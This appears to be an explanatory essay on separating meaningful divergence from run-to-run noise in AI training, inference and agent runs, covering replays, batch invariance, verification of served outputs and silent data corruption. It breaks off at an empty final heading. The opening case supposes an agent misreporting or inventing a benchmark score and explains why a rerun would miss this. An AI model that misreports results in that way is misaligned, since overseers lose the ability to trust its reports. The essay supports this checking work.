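# Telling Meaningful Divergence from Run-to-Run Noise in AI Training and Agent Runs

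## What repeating a run can show

Repeating an AI experiment almost never gives the same result. Training a model involves random choices, computers round their arithmetic, and an AI agent may approach a task differently when it tries again. Most of these differences are harmless, but a few are the only visible sign of a bug, a faulty chip or an apparent gain that isn't real. Anyone who repeats an experiment to check it has to judge whether a difference is harmless or a sign of a problem.

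Suppose an AI agent changes the recipe for training a coding model and reports that the model now solves 34% of a set of test problems, up from 31%. A second agent goes back to an earlier saved state of the training run, repeats the rest, and gets 32%, which is ten fewer problems than the first run if the test has 500. Someone must decide whether to stop the work that builds on the change. The three-point gain may be real and the repeat unlucky, or the change may have no effect and the original run was lucky. The restart may also have gone wrong for a reason unrelated to luck.

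### Training, inference and agents

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. A program runs the model on a small batch of data, measures the error, and applies an optimizer, a rule that adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step for each batch, often many thousands of times. A checkpoint saves the weights, the optimizer's running records and the position in the data so that training can resume from that point.

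A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator and so fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The generator is deterministic, so the same seed and the same number of draws in the same order produce the same "random" numbers. This holds only within one piece of software, because two libraries can turn the same seed into different internal states, as *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) describes.

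During inference, when a trained model produces output, a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. Raising the sampling temperature makes the program more likely to pick a less probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support model with four possible next tokens. The most probable token has a 64% chance of being picked at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. At temperature 0, the program normally picks it every time.

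An agent run puts such a model in a loop. The model's text triggers an action, such as a web search or a file edit, and the result goes back into the model's input. The loop continues until the agent stops.

### Replays and reruns

A replay repeats recorded steps with all controllable randomness held fixed, so its result should match the original exactly or nearly. An exact match, called bit-exact, is identical in every stored digit. Where the hardware or software rules that out, the person checking sets a tolerance, which is the largest difference they will still accept as numerical noise. A rerun repeats the procedure with fresh randomness, so its result should match only in distribution. This means that many reruns should scatter over the same range with the same average, but no single rerun has to equal the original.

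A replay tests whether these steps produced this result. In the opening case, it could reveal that an agent misreported its score or tested the wrong checkpoint, or that a processor made an arithmetic error. But it would also reproduce a 34% that came from luck or from a bug in the scoring program. A rerun tests whether the procedure reliably produces results like the one reported. It can show that a score was lucky, but it is poor at catching a false record. If an agent had made up the 34%, a rerun that scored 33% would seem to confirm it.

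Hydari and Iqbal explain why random sampling does not prevent a replay. If two copies of a model have the same input, the same arithmetic and random number generators in the same state, they compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they pick the same token. Their inputs and generator states then still match, so the next token must match too. If any of these conditions fails, the tokens are no longer guaranteed to match.

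Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that a snapshot can easily omit a condition needed to repeat a run. They saved snapshots of an agent's working environment at 24 points, with tools that failed at random and a fixed script choosing the actions in place of a model. From each snapshot they started five copies with the same seed. The copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they departed from the original run at 9 points when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and at 20 points when it was 20%. The snapshots did not record how far the original run had got through its stream of random numbers, so every copy resumed from the same wrong place in the stream. Once the researchers saved and restored the correct position, the copies matched the original at all 24 points. Agreement among the copies was therefore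 no evidence that they matched the original. The final grades never differed, so a check on scores alone would have missed the fault.

The second agent in the opening case may have done either kind of repeat. If it restored the full checkpoint and the state of every random number generator, it did a replay, and a gap of two points is far outside any numerical tolerance one would normally set in advance. If it drew new random numbers, it reran only the later part of training. The two runs then share the same random draws before the checkpoint, so comparing them can't show how much those draws affected the result. The first thing to find out about a surprising repeat is whether it was a replay or a rerun.

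Older terms for repeating research classify repeats by who does them and with what setup. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) recounts the definitions used by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. "Repeatability" means the same team with the same setup, "reproducibility" means a different team with the same setup, and "replicability" means a different team with a different setup. These terms don't distinguish a replay from a rerun, because a team that repeats its own work on its own machines may be doing either, depending on what it does with the seed.

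One project can need both exact and approximate matches. The replication notes in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), call for replays of recorded decisions to match exactly, computed statistics to match up to numerical precision, and randomized results to fall within stated intervals. One randomized procedure in the paper earned an average reward of −187.02 with its initial stream of random numbers, while five later streams gave results as low as −206.17. Anyone who repeated the procedure once and expected the original figure would have mistaken normal variation for a real discrepancy.

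### Where differences enter

Some variation between runs is present before training starts, because the seed sets the starting weights, the order of the data, and sometimes the choice of data. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), each of six seeds selected a different random subset of 300,000 training pairs. Training with one of the seeds fell short, which the paper tentatively attributes to unfavourable starting weights. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) collects several findings that the choice of seed can change reported results, including an earlier one by Reimers and Gurevych on systems that label the words in a sentence.

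Rounding occurs at every step of training and inference. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can change with the hardware, the software or, during inference, the other requests being processed. When two tokens are almost tied, these tiny differences can change which one ranks higher. This is one reason temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output.

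Token sampling causes larger differences, and agents amplify them. In a chat, a different token often changes only the wording. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query. One version selects customers whose status is "active", and another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries are nearly the same, but they return different data, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on that data.

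The agent's environment also changes between runs. Web pages and databases are updated, the time is different, and a service that responded in one run may time out in the next. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent these changes, so replaying an agent run requires a record of what the tools returned or a saved copy of the environment.

Another source of noise is the choice of test questions, which repeating a run on the same questions can't reveal. Suppose a model can solve a third of all problems of some kind, and a test uses 500 of them picked at random. Its score will typically differ from the true rate by about two points because of which problems were picked. This matters when someone claims that the new training recipe makes a model better at programming in general, not only on these 500 problems.

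### Noise floor, false alarms and power

A divergence is any difference between a run and its repeat. The noise floor is the spread of results among repeats in which nobody changed anything relevant, and a divergence is meaningful when the noise floor does not plausibly explain it. To measure the noise floor, people use calibration runs, which are repeats they know or assume to be sound.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made such measurements for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, running each configuration ten times on the same 500 software problems. One agent solved 31.4% on average, but its single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Across all configurations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The paper warns that an improvement from 31% to 33% based on single runs could be luck. These figures are, if anything, too small for the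 opening case, because they come from repeating only the agent's attempts with a finished model, and retraining the model adds more variation.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. To calculate it from n results, you subtract their average from each, square the differences, add them up, divide by n − 1 and take the square root. Five calibration runs that score 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35% average 33%. The squared differences are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10. Dividing by 4 gives 2.5, and the square root is about 1.6 points. When results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

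An alarm rule has a false alarm rate, which is the probability that it flags a sound repeat, and a power, which is the probability that it flags a real difference of a stated size. Suppose that many calibration runs of the new training recipe average 34%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a bell-shaped spread. The table gives both probabilities for three rules.

| The rule flags a repeat below | False alarm rate | Power if the true average is 31% | Power if the true average is 32.5% |
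|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| 32% | 9% | 75% | 37% |
| 33% | 25% | 91% | 63% |

Loosening the threshold increases power but also raises the false alarm rate. A power figure also means little without the size of the difference, because the strictest rule catches half of all three-point drops but only about a sixth of 1.5-point drops. Improving both power and the false alarm rate at once requires reducing the noise, for instance by averaging several repeats.

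A repeat that scores 32% triggers only the loosest of these rules, which also flags a quarter of all sound repeats. The table makes the evidence in the opening case look stronger than it is, because the 34% there is itself a single noisy score, and the gap between two such scores varies more than either score does alone. If the second agent did a rerun, its 32% is weak grounds for stopping the work. It is equally weak evidence that the new recipe helps, since a recipe no better than the old one would often score 32% too.

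### Missed problems and needless halts

How strict a rule should be depends on how much harm a missed problem or a needless halt would do. When a problem is missed, any work that people and agents build on the bad result is lost. A halt stops an experiment or a whole research program until someone has reviewed it, so a needless one leaves machines idle, delays work and takes up the reviewer's time. Reviewers who see too many needless halts also start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly.

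Both problems get worse when agents produce research faster than people can review it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of the pace. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports the company's figures, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026. A researcher who spent the whole workday checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Nobody can read everything at that ratio, though much of the running time may leave little to check.

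An undetected error then has longer to spread. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts by an internal model a day after their release in October 2026 because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. People caught that error within a day, but in a chain of experiments where each agent starts from the last one's checkpoint, a week without review could leave dozens of results that depend on a single bad one.

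More repeats also mean more false alarms, and so more needless halts. With 200 sound repeats a week, the strictest rule in the table raises about five false alarms and the loosest about fifty, and the same few reviewers have to handle them all.

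## Making model outputs repeatable

Reducing noise increases statistical power and lowers the false alarm rate, and much of the noise in model inference can be removed completely. Anyone who controls the software can remove sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed. Rounding noise is harder to remove, because doing so slows inference somewhat. On an ordinary server, rounding alone can make one prompt produce many different texts at temperature 0.

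### From a rounding error to a different text

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. The next number bfloat16 can hold after 1 is 1.0078125, and any result in between rounds to the nearer of the two. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just past the midpoint of 1.0039 and rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with far more digits, both orders give the same result.

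The order of addition depends on the kernel, the program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). It can also depend on how many requests the server handles together as a batch. Suppose each request requires a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens. In a large batch, each GPU core can add all 1,000 terms for one request. In a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into four parts of 250 terms and then add the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and sometimes the last digits of the result.

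The batch size depends on how many other requests reach the server at the same moment, which users can't see or control. So the same prompt can go through slightly different arithmetic each time.

This usually doesn't change the text, because one token is far ahead of the rest. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) recorded a near-tie in which one token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability, was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another. That is the smallest difference bfloat16 can represent at that size, but it reversed the order of two tokens at step 280, and the texts diverged from there.

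### Batch size and thread timing

Many people instead attribute the variation in outputs to thread timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each one adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of addition depends on which finishes first. Atomic adds do make results unpredictable.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that this is not the main cause. It noted that the forward pass, the computation that turns input into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. (Training also needs a backward pass, which sometimes contains them.) Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, although thousands of threads were running. But when the company multiplied a single row by a matrix and then repeated this with the row in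 a batch of 2,048, the row's results differed. The kernel was repeatable for a given batch, but a row's result could depend on the batch size.

The missing property is batch invariance, which means that a model's output for one request does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. To get it, the company rewrote the three operations that involve long sums (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that the order of addition stays the same at every batch size. In attention, for example, the new kernel always cuts the sum into pieces of a fixed length, so a sum of 1,000 terms becomes three pieces of 256 and a remainder of 232, however busy the server is.

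To test the fix, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. With the ordinary kernels, it got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

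This is strong evidence that batch effects caused the variation on that server, but other set-ups have additional causes. Qi and colleagues repeated a single prompt on an H100 GPU with nothing else in the batch and still got different texts. The variation stopped when they switched off one vendor-supplied attention component, though they did not establish which part of it was responsible. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe another cause in *Detent*. Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, the serving software may pick a different kernel when the batch size changes, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. A server that is supposed to be deterministic is therefore worth testing by sending the same prompt alone, in a full batch and among prompts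 of different lengths, and comparing the outputs token by token.

### What repeatable inference costs

Adding numbers in a fixed order rules out some of the optimizations that make kernels fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* introduced a deterministic mode that was about 34% slower on average. In one test, which batched prompts at random over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampled text repeatable at temperatures above 0. With further settings that made the training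 software deterministic, two reinforcement learning runs produced identical curves. At that time, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or guarantee identical results when a model was split across more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

On a shared server, one user who needs exact repetition can slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in one case a single deterministic request forced a whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It instead generates text with the fast kernels, checks it against a repeatable computation and redoes the parts that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary kernels but pads the input so that its shape stays the same. Qi and colleagues apply the same principle only to the requests that need exact repetition.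 Their method took less than half as long as the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another serving program, on the same work.

By November 2026, making outputs repeatable slowed generation only slightly in at least some set-ups. Xin and colleagues kept the fast kernels and fixed only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. After tuning for each workload, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Even the slower modes are often practical for checking a result, because a check involves far fewer requests than a public service handles.

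### How much rounding can move a score

Yuan and colleagues measured how much results vary without such fixes. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated this in three number formats: bfloat16, FP16 (also 16 bits, but with three more binary digits of precision) and FP32. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on two mathematics tests across the 12 configurations.

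| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, bfloat16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME 2024, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME 2024, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, bfloat16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

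AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by only about one point. A standard deviation based on 12 results is also imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 1/√(2 × 11), or about a fifth, of its value. The second model's standard deviations of 4.60 and 6.00 are therefore too close to show that FP16 is noisier than bfloat16.

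The two DeepSeek models vary more on AIME partly because they write long chains of reasoning before answering, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. In bfloat16, more than 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point when the configuration changed, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of those divergences did not change whether the answer was right, or the scores would have varied far more.

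Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to thread scheduling. But they varied the batch size and the hardware, so their results fit Thinking Machines Lab's explanation at least as well as their own.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. The team's compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when it was used. The team recommends FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature 0. Where the budget allows, it recommends sampling several answers per problem and reporting the average with error bars. For the model with the 9.15-point spread, averaging 16 sampled runs in bfloat16 reduced the variation between configurations to 1.7 points, and averaging 64 reduced it to 0.4. Averaging can make the score stable enough to compare, although it does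 not make any single answer repeatable.

### Which tokens are at risk

Rounding noise is easier to predict from token probabilities than from finished text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside changing sets of other prompts, using four models on four types of chip. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

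The logits themselves were about equally noisy everywhere. The difference comes from the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. A small change *d* in a token's logit changes its probability *p* by about

*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*

With *d* = 0.125, as in the near-tie above, a probability of 50% moves by about 3 percentage points and one of 99% by about 0.1. Since the size of the noise was similar across models and chips, Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run with recorded probabilities may be enough to estimate how likely an output is to change between runs. Answers with many near-ties are likely to change, while a short answer without any is likely to stay the same.

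Batch size is a less reliable guide to how much outputs will vary. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, so neither is a safe choice without a test on the set-up in question.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) studied activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and can serve as safety monitors, for instance to detect deception. It separated the effect of rounding itself from the effect of the changed text. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and 25% of outputs had diverged by the 20th token. In FP32, none had. If every token had the same chance *q* of diverging, the share of outputs still identical after *n* tokens would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A *q* of 1.4% fits the 25% figure and would leave about 24% of outputs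 identical after 100 tokens. In practice the chance varies between tokens, so this is only a rough estimate.

The probes were much more stable than the text. Across all changes of batch size and number format, only 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the prompt, which was the same in both runs. At the 20th generated token, 0.15% changed where the texts had matched and 12.9% where they had diverged. Overall, 2.76% of verdicts changed at that token, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. This suggests checking a recorded run by feeding its text back into the model rather than generating new text, so that one changed token can't affect everything after it.

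### Checking outputs without exact repetition

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this idea for when a checker can't reproduce the original server's hardware, software or load. The checker needs the model's weights, the prompt, the recorded output, the sampling settings and the seed. They run the whole recorded text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and work out which token the model should have picked at each position.

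Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total. For token *i*, with logit ℓᵢ, temperature *T* and noise *g*ᵢ determined by the seed, the total is

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

The checker scores each position by subtracting the recorded token's total from the highest total. The score is 0 if the checker would have picked the same token, small if the two tokens were nearly tied, and large if the recorded token is hard to explain. The checker caps each score so that one extreme value can't dominate, then averages the scores over a batch of tokens.

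Suppose that at temperature 1 the checker calculates logits of 12.0 for "and" and 11.5 for "but", and the seed gives noise of 0.2 and 0.8. The totals are 12.2 and 12.3, so the checker would pick "but". If the recorded token is "and", the score is 0.1. A batch of 1,000 tokens with 20 such mismatches has an average score of 0.002. A batch of the same size with 70 mismatches that average 0.7 has an average score of 0.049.

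The threshold comes from calibration runs on trusted hardware. If 99% of sound 1,000-token batches score below 0.004, setting the threshold there gives a false alarm rate of about 1%. That threshold flags the second batch but not the first. These figures are invented but realistic. In the experiments, the checker and a sound server typically agreed on more than 98% of tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues compressed the weights of one Qwen model to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, agreement fell to 93% and the average score rose to 0.05.

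The measure of detection is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Detection of the 4-bit compression reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For the same Qwen model, the table gives a stricter version of AUC that counts only performance at false alarm rates below 1%.

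| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens (the "KV cache") compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test missed the wrong temperature because the correct runs used for calibration came from two types of GPU, whose differences raised the noise floor. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this error. Calibration runs should therefore match the set-up under test as closely as possible.

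Averaging can also hide rare faults. In another experiment, the sampler chose 1% of tokens at random from the model's top two candidates, regardless of their probabilities. The average score did not detect this in the same Qwen model, but a version that counted only the most extreme scores detected it with 10,000 tokens.

Without a shared seed, the checker can request outputs at temperature 0 and test whether each token was the model's top choice. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five companies that served the same Llama model. Some came close to the reference. Two of those that scored worse used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, but not that anything is broken.

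A related test called Activation-DiFR detects 4-bit compression from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. It doesn't need a shared seed, but the server must be able to save a compressed record of the model's internal activations. The test checks only the computation before sampling, so it can't show that the sampler picked tokens correctly.

For the coding model that scored 34% and then 32%, either test could help show whether the recorded answers came from the claimed checkpoint. A checkpoint from much earlier in training would probably stand out, but one saved a few steps away might differ from the right one by less than the rounding noise. In that case, comparing the files directly would be a better check.

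### What determinism leaves open

A deterministic run is still one draw from a wide range of possible runs. Suppose someone tests the coding model ten times in deterministic mode and gets 34.0% every time. The standard deviation is zero only because all ten runs repeat the same draw. Another seed or a slightly reworded prompt might give a repeatable 32% or 35%. Anyone who took zero as the noise floor would treat either score as a meaningful change. Calibration runs for a rerun therefore need fresh seeds, even if the server is deterministic.

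Deterministic inference also can't remove noise from a comparison between two trained models. Different weights produce different logits, so the models can choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, even if the models are equally good. If the second agent retrained the coding model with a new random seed, deterministic inference would make both scores repeatable but wouldn't show whether randomness in training caused the gap between them.

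The guarantee also holds only while the set-up stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result, and Xin and colleagues promise bitwise identical results only for one deployment with fixed settings. *CoRun* mentions some newer kernels that keep the order of addition the same when the number of GPUs changes, but a software update can still change the results. A useful record of a run includes the seed, the GPU type and number, the software versions, the number format and the serving settings. For agents, the record must also cover the environment, and agents' scores vary even at temperature 0.

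### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that making inference deterministic is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, they point out, and a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of it. They make four claims:

- A model that looks reliable on one fixed answer may often fail when the prompt is reworded, and it may also be able to solve problems that its single answer gets wrong.
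- Abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger can be invisible if testers look only at the most probable answer.
- Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and combine them, for example by majority vote, lose their advantage when every line is the same.
- Rare dangerous answers appear only in repeated sampling, so tests with one answer per prompt underestimate the risk.

They would aim for stable distributions and stable meaning rather than identical bits. A distribution is stable if the share of each kind of answer stays about the same when sampling is repeated. Meaning is stable if the substance stays the same even when the wording varies.

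These are good objections to judging a model by one answer at temperature 0, but much weaker objections to repeatable arithmetic, which doesn't require temperature 0. With seeded sampling, as in SGLang's deterministic mode, a tester can draw 1,000 different answers from 1,000 seeds and reproduce any of them later. Voting among lines of reasoning still works. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise and accept that identical bits are extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything) and some scientific audits.

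Their warning about rare failures still matters for anyone planning a test. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 200 attempts, repeated runs at temperature 0 will probably never show it. Seeing it with 95% probability takes about 600 independent samples, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They also object that determinism lets an attacker who has found a harmful prompt reproduce the result reliably. That may be a reason for a public service to choose fresh seeds that users can't control, but testers still need recorded seeds so that they can reproduce a rare dangerous answer and find out what caused it.

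## Replaying training steps from a checkpoint

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a single wrong number can affect everything that follows. A program can check part of a training run by replaying it from a checkpoint and comparing the resulting weights with the recorded ones. If the training is bit-exact, the tolerance is zero and any mismatch is a fault. If rounding varies between runs, the person checking has to measure how far fault-free replays end up from the original and set the tolerance above that distance.

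### When every bit should match

Training can be reproduced bit for bit on a single type of hardware. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, repeatedly got identical models on one type of GPU by fixing the seed and software version and turning on deterministic algorithms. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used a compiler that fixes the order of instructions and got identical results for the same computation on 15 healthy cloud servers.

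The easiest way to compare two sets of weights is to compare their hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint, and changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely. If *W* is the recorded set of weights, *W*′ is the replayed set and *h* is the hash function, the rule is to raise an alarm whenever

*h*(*W*′) ≠ *h*(*W*)

For a model with 7 billion weights in FP32, comparing hashes means comparing 32 bytes instead of 28 gigabytes. But a hash doesn't show how large a difference is, so investigating a mismatch still requires the weights.

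The false alarm rate is zero only if the setup is deterministic, which calibration runs can test. If *n* sound replays all match, the true mismatch rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 replays.

An incomplete checkpoint, such as one that lacks the state of a random number generator, also causes mismatches. In reinforcement learning, a replay also needs the recorded outputs the model trained on, or a deterministic way to regenerate them. A simple test is to save a checkpoint, train for 50 more steps, restore the checkpoint, repeat the 50 steps and compare hashes.

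If a replay fails after the set-up has passed this test, a second replay on another machine of the same type helps to locate the fault:

- If the two replays match each other but not the record, the original run probably contained the fault. The record may also omit something, as with the agent snapshots whose copies agreed only with one another.
- If one replay matches the record, the machine that ran the other replay is suspect.
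- If all three results differ, the likeliest explanation is that some source of variation is still uncontrolled.

The second machine matters because a defective chip may make the same mistake twice.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Manufacturing defects and ageing parts can cause it, sometimes only at high temperatures or under heavy load. Most large computers have error-correcting memory, but this protects stored data, not arithmetic (*Calibrating the Checksum*, 2026).

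Such faults are rare on any one chip but common in large training runs, and reported counts include only the ones someone noticed. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption. That was 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

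To see what the faults do to a model, Ma and colleagues paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one. They ran the same deterministic training on both, so any difference had to come from faulty hardware. At a single step, the faults never changed the gradient (the list of adjustments that would reduce the model's error) by more than 5.1% of its size. During pretraining, the loss, which measures the model's error, looked the same on faulty and healthy servers even as the weights drifted apart. One faulty server made no detectable errors for about 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

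When the team fine-tuned a model on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and accuracy on one task fell from 90.79% to zero. Watching the loss would therefore have missed most of the faults, while an exact replay can reveal even harmless ones. These are still worth finding because the same server may do more damage in the next run.

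General stress tests don't reliably find these machines. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that faults often depend on the data, so a GPU can pass a stress test and still fail on particular training inputs. SDCHunter, the system it describes, therefore replays the exact workload and data that led to the failure. It has mitigated 40 incidents in production at ByteDance. Google had earlier used deterministic replay to isolate incorrect computations during Gemini's training, and also ran scanners for silent data corruption on standby machines.

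### Comparing copies of a model

Large training runs usually contain several full copies of the model, which can be compared without any replay. In data-parallel training, each copy, called a replica, runs on its own group of GPUs and computes a gradient from its own part of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights should remain identical.

The AI company Poolside used this property to check its coding models, the larger of which has 225.8 billion parameters and trained on 6,144 GPUs. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodic checks that hash the weights of every replica and require all the hashes to match. During one run, Poolside identified a machine that was making arithmetic errors without reporting them, which caused the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) to peak at about a million. The machine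 had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the numbers inside the model were smaller. Poolside removed it, and training continued after a short period of correction.

The hash checks also exposed software bugs. Some operations in Muon, the optimizer Poolside used, were not deterministic, and the company fixed this by forcing deterministic algorithms. In another case, the program that saved checkpoints changed the number format of some optimizer settings. One replica then used 64-bit values while all the others used 32-bit ones, so the weights slowly drifted apart. A check that tolerated small differences could have missed this drift for a long time. A mismatch without a hardware fault is therefore not necessarily a false alarm, though these cases don't show what share of faults the checks caught.

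Comparing weights across replicas can't catch a wrong gradient computed by one replica, because the error enters the averaged gradient and every replica applies the same wrong update. The weights and their hashes still match. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out this gap in an earlier scheme based on comparing replicas.

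Ma and colleagues suggest adding an extra "shadow" replica. At each step, it would repeat the work of one ordinary replica and compare the two gradients before they enter the average. With 100 replicas checked in turn, one that was always wrong would be caught within 100 steps. An error that affected one replica at one step would have only a 1% chance of being caught.

Checksums take less computation than repeating the work. Suppose a GPU multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39), which adds up to 56. The program can get the same total by adding the rows first, which gives (4, 6), and then multiplying by the vector, which gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a faulty GPU returns (17, 38), its result adds up to 55 instead of 56.

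In low-precision arithmetic, however, the totals can differ slightly even on working hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. It also covers only matrix multiplication. Checksums did not reliably detect the errors on Ma and colleagues' faulty servers. Altenbernd and colleagues think the faults probably lay outside the matrix multiplication units. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputation may be the best way to detect silent data corruption.

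### Recomputing a suspect step

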